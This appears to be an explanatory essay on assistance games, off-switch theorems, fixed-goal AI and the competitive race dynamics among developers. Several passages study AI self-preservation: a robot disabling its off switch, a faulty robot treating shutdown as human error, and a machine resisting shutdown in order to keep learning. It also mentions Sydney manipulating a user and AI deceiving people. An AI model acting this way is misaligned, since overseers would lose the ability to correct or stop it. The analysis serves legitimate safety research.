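# Can assistance games stop a developer from building a fixed-goal AI?

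## How an assistance game makes a machine defer

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing for certain what the person wants. The two share one payoff, the person's, which only the person knows. A machine that plays this game well has reason to defer, which means asking, waiting, accepting correction and letting people switch it off, because the person may know better what would be good. Much of the theory comes from the group around Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who proposes it as a way to keep control of machines more capable than their makers.

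The theory covers only machines that someone has chosen to build this way. It doesn't stop a developer from giving a capable machine a fixed goal instead. Proofs, chips, laws and incentives might, but it helps to know first what the deferential machine does differently, and why.

### The standard model and Russell's three principles

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the ordinary way of building AI the standard model. People write down an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A route planner, for example, might be given the objective of reaching a destination in the least time. A reinforcement learning system is given a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, and learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward. A fixed-goal system is a machine of this kind that treats its objective as complete and certain.

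People are bad at writing objectives down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. This is a nuisance in a vacuum cleaner, but Russell worries that a far more capable machine would pursue an equally mistaken objective by gathering resources and stopping anyone who tried to interfere.

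His alternative rests on three principles, which he set out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and restates in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has one objective, to satisfy human preferences as far as it can.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what humans do.

Russell reads "what humans do" broadly. Commands and choices count, and so do inaction, artifacts and social structures.

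Uncertainty about preferences changes a machine's behaviour only if the machine can learn more about the objective while it is running, as Russell grants. Suppose a machine cannot tell whether an action is worth +10 or −10 to its owner, and no further evidence will ever arrive. It may as well average the two values and act on the result, as a standard-model machine would. Russell sees the flow of information from human to machine as the main difference between assistance games and the standard model. The standard model is the special case in which people can specify everything relevant, as in a board game.

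### The game, formally

In 2014 Fern and colleagues described a digital assistant that helps a person reach a goal it cannot observe, but they modelled the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors made the person a player. They called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. "Assistance game" is the later and now more common name. (Hadfield-Menell himself, in an interview with Filan (2021), treats CIRL as the simplest member of a wider family of assistance games.)

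The game has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human, A^H, and another for the robot, A^R;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which fix how likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible preference parameters, one of which, θ, describes what this human wants;
- a single reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
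- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the starting probabilities over the first state and the human's preferences, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game starts with a draw of s₀ and θ from the prior. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and collect the reward. The robot updates its probabilities over θ based on the human's actions, and both players aim to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. The robot never adopts the human's wants as its own. In the 2016 paper's example, a robot that watches its owner in the morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

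Because the human knows that the robot is watching, she has a reason to teach it. In the paper's toy example, she can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot can then make 90 of either kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and acting alone she would make two, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is her best choice for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone acting alone would choose it only at exactly 0.5. The shared payoff gives the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, though neither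 was programmed to do so.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). The robot needs to keep only its current probabilities over θ, not the full history of play. Solving this POMDP is exponentially easier than the general problem of coordinating two players with private information, but it is still hard, and that difficulty has shaped what researchers have built since.

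### The off switch, with numbers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the clearest case of deference, a game with a single decision. The robot has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

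Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability p and −10 otherwise. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot knows only p. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If it defers, a rational human vetoes the action whenever it is bad, so the −10 becomes 0 and the expected value is 10p. At p = 0.7, the expected value is 4 if the robot acts at once and 7 if it defers.

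The robot should therefore defer, and it needs no special attachment to obedience to get there. A veto arrives only when the action would have done harm, and harm to the human is a loss to the robot too. For p of at least 0.5 the gain from deferring is 10p − (20p − 10), which comes to 10(1 − p). That is the robot's probability of being wrong, multiplied by the 10 points that a veto saves. (Below 0.5 the robot's next best option is to switch itself off, and the gain is 10p.)

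| Probability p that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that a robot facing a rational human never does worse by waiting, whatever probabilities it assigns to the action's possible values. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for the theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker, because the human's choice reveals whether the action's value is above or below zero.

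An off switch is worth keeping only if the robot treats a press as evidence about what the human wants. If lightning replaced the human and struck half the time regardless of the action's value, waiting at p = 0.7 would yield half of 4, or 2, and the robot would do better to block the lightning. *The Off-Switch Game* contrasts this with an earlier proposal by Soares and colleagues, who tried to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would tolerate shutdown. At best, this made the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

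The gain from asking shrinks as the robot grows more confident, and it reaches zero at p = 1. The original game also puts no penalty on asking, though in practice there usually is one, because people take time to answer and tire of questions. If each question lowers the payoff by 0.5, the robot stops asking once 10(1 − p) falls below 0.5, which happens when p is above 0.95. An owner would want a household robot to stop asking at that point if its confidence is well founded. This rule also means that the robot's uncertainty is its only reason to defer.

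### When the human errs

*The Off-Switch Game* drops the strong assumption that the human is rational, using the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the car to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of any fault in its driving.

Suppose the human in the binary example makes the wrong call with probability e, either vetoing a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth 10(p − e), and for p of at least 0.5 the gain over acting at once is 10(1 − p − e). So the robot defers only while the human's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. At p = 0.7, the gain is 2 if the human errs one time in ten and zero if the human errs three times in ten. If the human errs more often than that, the robot acts without asking. With the question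 fee of 0.5 and a one-in-ten error rate, the robot stops asking above p = 0.85, compared with 0.95 when the human makes no errors.

People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the paper's model of error accounts for this. The human lets an action of value U proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is, from 0 (faultless) to infinity (a coin toss). With stakes of ±10, she errs about 12 per cent of the time when β is 5, and at p = 0.7 the robot stops deferring when β passes roughly 11.8.

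For a robot whose probabilities over U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive Δ to keep the switch working:

Δ = σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, so the expected slope dπ/dU measures how closely her decisions track the action's value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more incentive to defer when it is less certain of the action's value and when the human's judgement is better. The subtracted term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the set-up as a game in which Nature draws the action's value and only the human sees it. The two-valued example here is about the simplest case of this game.

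In the off-switch paper's calculations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. A designer who makes it more uncertain than that strengthens its incentive to wait, but past a point the robot becomes less useful, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. A developer under commercial pressure would notice that an underconfident robot is ineffective before noticing that an overconfident one is hard to correct.

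### The coffee robot

Now suppose a robot has the fixed goal of fetching coffee and is certain that success is worth 10. Let q be the probability that somebody presses its off switch on the way. The robot's expected payoff is 10(1 − q) if the switch works and 10 if the switch is disabled. However small q is, the robot does better by disabling the switch, as long as doing so reduces its payoff by less than 10q. No one has to program a survival instinct for this to happen because, in a line the off-switch paper borrows from Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

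The bottom row of the table is the fixed-goal robot, which puts all its probability on one value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for this robot only if the human's decisions are perfectly rational with respect to that value. Even then, it does no better by waiting than by not waiting. It judges the human against its own goal, whether or not that goal is right. Suppose the owner presses the off switch because the kitchen is on fire. An assistance-game robot takes the press as evidence that fetching coffee has become a bad idea. The fixed-goal robot can't draw that conclusion, so the owner's good judgement, which protects her in the assistance game, doesn't stop it from treating the press as an obstacle.

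### What researchers have built

For most of a decade, researchers studied assistance games only on small two-dimensional grids with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a much larger game, set in a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft, with a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten block types. The human has a blueprint of a house that the assistant cannot see. There are more than 10^400 possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns the pair +1, and each incorrect one earns −1.

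Standard reinforcement learning failed at this. Trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, the assistant learned that most of its guesses were wrong, so it built almost nothing. With added help from the researchers, it built about 7 per cent of the house. One of their fixes was to reward the assistant only for its own actions, a small change that removed the shared payoff. They note that this breaks the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting so that it could take those actions itself.

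AssistanceZero separates predicting the human's goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible futures. AlphaZero's search requires the outcome and reward of each move, which an assistant can't determine in advance because both depend on the human and her hidden goal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained the network to also predict the blocks in the finished house and the human's next action, and the search uses both predictions to plan. To train the assistant, they settled on a simulated human that combined imitation of real players with some planning. The imitation data came from 18 building sessions by five people.

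With this simulated partner, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the partner's own actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, which the team trained to imitate a human expert, much as chatbots are trained in their early stages, built about 3 per cent. Then 16 people each built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant broke a block or two that AssistanceZero had misplaced, it would often remove the rest of the mistake unprompted. This is deference of a sort, because it used the correction as information about the goal. But the study measured help with building, and did not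 give the assistant an off switch and a reason to disable it.

Two papers from July 2026 develop the theory in much smaller settings. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, then the assistant responds after seeing only her action. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. The shortfall per round shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two sides share a code in advance. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction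 unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Those guarantees come with conditions that matter in practice. The human also has to follow an algorithm, and her preferences may change from round to round but not in response to what the assistant does. The running time grows with the number of possible preferences, which makes the approach impractical in a game with 10^400 of them.

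In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) ask when a robot can determine the human's goal after a single move. In their example, a person and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes. Partway through, only a block at the side makes progress towards shape A, while a block at the side or on top makes progress towards shape B. Suppose the robot interprets the person's moves as if she were working alone, which is the usual approach in inverse reinforcement learning. When it sees a block go to the side, it reasons that half the people who wanted B would have done the same. If its prior probability for A was b, its new probability is at most 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. In that case the robot finishes shape B whatever the person does, even though it is uncertain about her goal and is trying to help. Lazarski and Fernández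 Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that no action of hers can correct it in time.

The remedy is to have the robot assume that the person knows it is watching. Someone who wanted B would then place her block on top, which only B calls for, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this mutual reasoning exactly solves a class of games in which the goals differ enough. The assumption has its own risk, since real people may not be signalling at all. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that reads actions literally, paired with a human who teaches, does better than a robot that expects teaching, paired with a human who doesn't teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that their robot is at least easier to steer, whether or not its model of the human is accurate. Both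 points can be true, and how much each matters depends on the people who use the robot.

All of these worlds are much smaller than the ones where deployed AI works. A chat or coding assistant takes open-ended requests from strangers, and no one can list everything they might want or score each step with a +1. In 2021 Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he saw assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. He thought that building one directly with the technology of the time would not meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the available methods could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough for systems capable of posing a threat. AssistanceZero partly addresses this problem by learning from practice to predict the goal, though it does so in a grid of 1,100 positions.

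Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying assistance games to language models as future work, but offer only a sketch. Messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would be the hidden preferences. One language model would play the human and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. But its reward would still come from a model's reading of a written task, and Laidlaw and colleagues have not tested how far it would defer to a real person with unwritten wishes.

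## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves open

The safety results for assistance games are conditional, because they apply only if someone builds a machine that plays the game. The argument that the design isn't enough has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a machine solves the assistance game, it benefits the human.
2. Nothing in that result constrains a machine that doesn't solve the game.
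3. One capable fixed-goal system may be enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. So the design alone cannot prevent that catastrophe.

### Testing the premises

The claim that solving the game benefits the human holds under stricter conditions than its wording suggests. The off-switch theorem assumes that the human is rational, that there is only one decision, and that the robot's probabilities match the actual distribution of the action's possible values. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines what happens when the game is repeated, the human is not rational, or her feedback has a cost. These minor changes can produce machines that no longer accept correction, though some still behave almost deferentially, which might prevent the worst outcomes.

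Earlier proofs also assume that the human knows everything the machine knows, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote. Suppose a delivery robot has seen that the usual road is flooded, and its owner, who hasn't, would veto the detour. Her veto would be rational given what she knows, but if the robot waits for her decision and can't explain itself, she loses the delivery. A robot that works for her benefit may therefore have a reason not to defer to her. In a similar model of shutdown in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot can block or cause its own shutdown, and its payoff depends only on how well it realises human preferences.

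Russell acknowledges in *Human Compatible* that the results so far apply to a simplified setting, but he believes they will hold in more realistic ones. His example is a self-driving car at a four-way stop. When his colleagues treated the problem as an assistance game, the car backed up a little to show that it wouldn't go first, a signal nobody had programmed. But the car had no reason to resist anyone, so the example doesn't test whether it would let its owner stop it.

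The result doesn't constrain other machines. This is a point of logic, so it needs no evidence. A design this useful might spread by itself, but that depends on what developers want, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The weakest premise is that one fixed-goal system may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Fixed-goal systems such as route planners are already common, and any harm they do falls well short of that. So the premise depends on how capable the system is, and nobody can yet say how capable it would have to be. In the *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Russell admitted that researchers did not know how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk, or how to identify the earlier systems that might lead to them.

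A fixed-goal AI wouldn't need a body to do harm, because AI systems can already send email, buy services online (including DNA synthesis) and hire people to do the rest. A more intelligent system could also deceive people about its intentions. But its opponents would have capable machines too, and if it were much weaker than those machines, it might do no more damage than an ordinary computer virus.

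Suppose, for illustration, that 100 developers can each build a capable system, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of giving it a fixed goal. On average, 99 of them comply. But if one fixed-goal system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If defenders stop 95 per cent of such systems, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

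The design can't guarantee safety if even one non-complying system might cause a catastrophe. Showing that a catastrophe is likely would require real figures in place of the invented ones.

### Dr. Evil and the 2023 concession

Russell acknowledges the gap in the last chapter of *Human Compatible*. He imagines a future in which software must follow a design template proved safe and controllable before anyone can sell it or connect it to the internet. Under the heading "Misuse", he gives the example of Dr. Evil, who is plotting world domination and would find such rules intolerable. Criminals, terrorists and rogue nations would have an incentive to get around the rules.

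Russell is less worried that malicious developers would succeed in their schemes than that "they would fail by losing control over poorly designed intelligent systems". The danger is greatest if those systems have evil objectives and access to weapons. A malicious developer's fixed-goal machine would also threaten the developer, because it has the same reason to stop its maker from switching it off as to stop anyone else.

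Russell calls the result "a very serious policing problem". He thinks the world is already losing to malware and cybercrime, and cites an estimate of more than two billion victims and a cost of around $600 billion a year. He expects highly intelligent malware to be much harder to defeat. He still supports regulation, since laws against murder are worth having even though people often break them. But the comparison is limited, because a murder law that sometimes fails still saves many lives, while a law that stops most dangerous machines may not prevent a catastrophe if one machine is enough to cause it.

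In his testimony, Russell listed four lines of research on AI that is safe by design:

- systems that learn human preferences, including assistance games;
- systems confined to provably sound reasoning;
- systems built from components with well-defined meanings;
- formal verification of software in general.

He said that none of them addresses the possibility "that bad actors will deliberately deploy highly capable but unsafe AI systems". He added that open-source AI would make this increasingly likely and that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible", so he turned to hardware.

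Russell also conceded, in a footnote to the testimony, that assistance games were far from developed enough to serve as a template that regulators could require. So in 2023 the law could not have imposed the design even on developers willing to use it. AssistanceZero came later, but it is still far from a template for general use.

### Malice, haste, accident and loyalty

Russell's concession is about bad actors, but a developer can fail to comply without being one. Developers can end up with a dangerous machine in several ways, which call for different remedies.

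Dr. Evil is an example of a developer who deliberately chooses a fixed goal. He may know that a safer design exists, but publishing it, improving it or making it cheaper won't help if he doesn't want to use it.

Other developers choose a fixed goal because they are in a hurry and the goal is easy to measure. Social media recommender systems, which companies trained to maximise clicks or engagement, are probably the nearest existing example. According to Russell, theoretical analysis and simulations suggest that these systems raise those numbers partly by changing users so that their choices become more predictable. He expects this to make people's views more extreme, but says that researchers cannot test the idea at scale because the companies are too secretive. Presumably none of these companies set out to polarise anyone, and a developer like this might well accept a better design if one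 were available at a reasonable price.

A machine may also acquire a goal that nobody gave it. Language models learn to imitate human writing, and people write with goals in mind, such as persuading a reader or finding a spouse. Russell thinks the models may pick up these goals too. His example is Sydney, an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In February 2023 it told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it.

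A single conversation is weak evidence of a goal. Russell also expects such goals to depend on the conversation and to conflict between users, so whatever Sydney was pursuing was not fully fixed. Still, he argues that nobody can tell what goals these models have acquired. If he is right, a developer could sincerely promise not to build a fixed-goal system and be unable to tell whether it had built one.

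The remaining case is a machine that defers perfectly to a person who wants to hurt others. Such a person would do better with this machine than with a fixed-goal one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) notes in an aside that much of the discussion assumes there is only one human. Building a machine that refuses its owner's order to commit murder would take more work.

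Russell considers two kinds of machine for a world with many people. A loyal machine counts only its owner's preferences, so it gives other people no weight if its owner doesn't care about them. He doubts that rules could restrain it for long, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would find loopholes. The other kind weighs everyone's preferences, which stops a malicious owner from turning it against the rest of the world. But few people would buy such a machine, because it may not do much for its owner. In Russell's example, a household robot leaves its owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more urgently.

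Russell also discusses changing the people instead. In *Human Compatible* he advises "extreme caution" about engineering preferences on a global scale, though he finds it tempting to use machines to make people more altruistic and less sadistic, proud and envious. Any compromise between loyalty to the owner and impartiality requires someone to decide how much weight the owner's preferences get. A law that required only deference would not settle that weighting, and a malicious owner's machine would comply with it.

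### How close the two designs are

Formally, a fixed-goal system is an extreme case of an assistance game, in which the machine's prior puts all its probability on one goal. Under Bayes' rule, the machine multiplies each goal's prior probability by how well that goal explains what the human did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A goal that starts with zero probability therefore stays at zero, whatever the human does.

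Suppose a machine gives some small probability to the idea that its goal is wrong. Its owner objects to its plans, and she judges them wrongly one time in ten. Each objection is then nine times as likely if the goal is wrong as if it is right. If her errors are independent, the machine's beliefs change like this:

| Starting probability that the goal is wrong | Probability after three objections | Objections needed to pass 50 per cent |
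|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99 per cent | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 88 per cent | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 42 per cent | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.07 per cent | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

Seven objections can persuade a machine that starts with a one-in-a-million doubt about its goal, but no number of objections can persuade a machine that starts with no doubt. The two machines could have the same planner, skills and model of the world, and differ only in their prior, so much of the work that goes into a capable assistant would also be useful to someone who wanted a fixed-goal system. Anyone who can edit the prior can turn the deferential machine into a fixed-goal one. In a trained neural network, the prior may not be stored in any one place, so the change would probably take further training.

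The reverse change is harder. The developer has to spread the probability over more goals and also give the machine a sound model of how people's actions depend on what they want. Without that model, the machine can be as hard to correct as the block-stacking robot that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe. They show that this problem can arise whenever every best move towards one goal is also a best move towards another.

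### When a compliant machine stops deferring

Some critics argue that even a machine built to play an assistance game could stop deferring. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017; conference version 2018) considers what happens if the machine's programmers make a mistake. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

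One time in ten, the programmers get a sign wrong, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. It still has the correct prior over θ and listens to the human. But it believes the risky action is better for both values of θ, so it takes that action whatever she recommends. In 5 per cent of cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, she loses on average whatever she does.

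Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot thinks carrying on is better than shutting down for either value of θ, so a press gives it no reason to stop. It already assumes the human occasionally makes mistakes, and it can treat the press as a mistake. The earlier theorems don't cover this robot, because they assume its beliefs about the human's reward are correct. Carey adds that a trivial change to the example produces the same failure from a wrong prior. The example limits the theorems' scope but doesn't refute them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left misspecified models for future work.

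Carey then tries several repairs:

- The programmers can hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The human then gets 0.9 on average, but only if the faulty robot has no way to avoid the situation in which the button works.
- They can give the robot a large reward for shutting down. But then it shuts down even when it is working properly, and achieves nothing.
- They can compensate the robot for what it would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little, and fails if it gains even slightly, for instance by reusing the button's parts.

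Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has defended a different objection, which applies even if the programmers make no such mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of it in *The Off-Switch Game*, where they warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this warning into a general argument.

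In Astral Codex Ten's version, a machine thinks it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, someone tries to switch it off, so it drops that theory. If it guesses between the other two, it can expect half the value it could achieve if it knew the answer. If it shuts down, it expects people to achieve some fraction h of that value themselves, so it prefers shutdown when h is more than a half. With more theories left, a guess is less likely to be right, so a smaller h is enough.

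But the machine can also stay on, study people until it knows what they want, and then act on it. If learning takes little effort and the machine is better than people at getting results, this is better than shutting down, so a machine that expects to learn what people want later has a reason to resist shutdown.

A machine that is uncertain which theory is right will still behave like a fixed-goal machine if nothing people do can tell it the answer, because it then has no reason to defer to them.

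In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell objected that the machine in the example could be certain of something so bad only if its prior gave zero probability to everything people really want. In that case, the argument is just a restatement of the point that a machine with a fixed goal won't want to be switched off. If the prior missed the truth by only 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He also pointed out that staying on to observe is itself an action, and the machine would ask before taking it unless it was sure people would agree.

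Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can write today to end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that did the right thing, but even that machine wouldn't let anyone edit the rule. Astral Codex Ten does not take a side, and suggests that the two disagree mainly about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

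Russell's 99.9 per cent is reassuring only if the error is small when measured in value to people. A small error in the code can be large by that measure, as in Carey's example, where one wrong sign loses 50 points. Yudkowsky's prediction that every available rule would fail badly is also far from proven. Both claims depend on whether the designers have given the machine a good enough prior and a good enough way to learn.

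A developer could adopt the assistance-game design in good faith and still release a machine that ignored its off switch, which makes enforcement harder. An inspector would have to check not only whether the machine was playing an assistance game, but also its prior, its reward function and its model of human behaviour. The machine might also defer during the inspection, while it was still uncertain, and stop deferring once it had learned more.

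Carey would rather rely on a simple shutdown module, with code that people could ideally verify, that could override the rest of the system even if the programmers had made large errors elsewhere. The machine would also need a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such systems are feasible, but he doesn't give a design for one. An inspector might be able to verify the module, but would still have to find out whether the rest of the machine had an incentive to bypass it.

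## Whether self-interest would stop developers

Enforcement would matter much less if developers had reasons of their own to build machines that defer. A hopeful argument says that they do:

1. Nobody gains from a machine they can't control.
2. Developers know this.
3. Deferential assistants are also better products.
4. So developers will choose deference.

There is a strong case for the first premise, since even a malicious developer would do better with a machine it could switch off. But the premise is obviously true only of a machine that is certain to escape control. More often, a developer has to choose between a slow design and a faster one that will probably stay under control. The faster one may seem worth the risk, particularly to a company that expects to be beaten otherwise, because the company can lose only what it has, however many other people its machine harms.

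Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the Boeing 737 Max as a case of self-regulation failing under competition. Boeing had good reason not to sell an unsafe aircraft, but it was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result.

### A race between teams that know the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which the first two premises are true and disasters happen anyway. It works like this:

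- There are n teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution costs speed.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
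- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is enmity. At 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, where neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each team wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5 if both choose complete safety. If one team lowers its safety level to about 0.82, it wins two races in three and its expected payoff rises to 0.54, while its rival's falls to 0.33. The rival then does better by lowering its own safety level, and the teams keep cutting until both are at 0.5, where neither can gain by changing its level alone (a Nash equilibrium). Each team then expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it expected under complete safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

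The general result comes from comparing the benefit and harm to a team of cutting safety by a small amount, ε. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se, the difference in value between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes those wins riskier by ε. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en).

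The answer changes if teams know their own capability, x, or everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its capability margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would need a safety level Δ below the leader's. Overtaking would be worth s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e), so the leader can raise s as high as Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. In the formulas below, k stands for en − e + 1, and no safety level goes above 1.

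| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities at all | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ is at least en |
| Its own capability | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is below k, otherwise k^n/((n + 1)µ^n) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e, otherwise the same plus (µ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) |

With numbers put in, the chances of disaster look like this:

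| Race | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. For example, when enmity (e) is 0.5 and the importance of capability (µ) is 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

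Less intuitively, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own position nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, as does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own position or everyone's depends on the other numbers, as the last two rows show.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions slow developers down, and a developer who lost little speed by building a deferential AI would face less pressure to cut corners. It also assumes a single winner and no second chances. Still, the model challenges the step from the first two premises to the conclusion, because its teams cut corners even though they know exactly how dangerous their choices are and would all be better off if everyone were careful. Russell also compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma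 in *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, an interview on the podcast The Trajectory.

### When everyone means well

Real developers don't know exactly how dangerous their choices are, and they disagree about it. In 1859, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. One grazier, Thomas Austin, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate what happens when any one member of a group can act for all of them.

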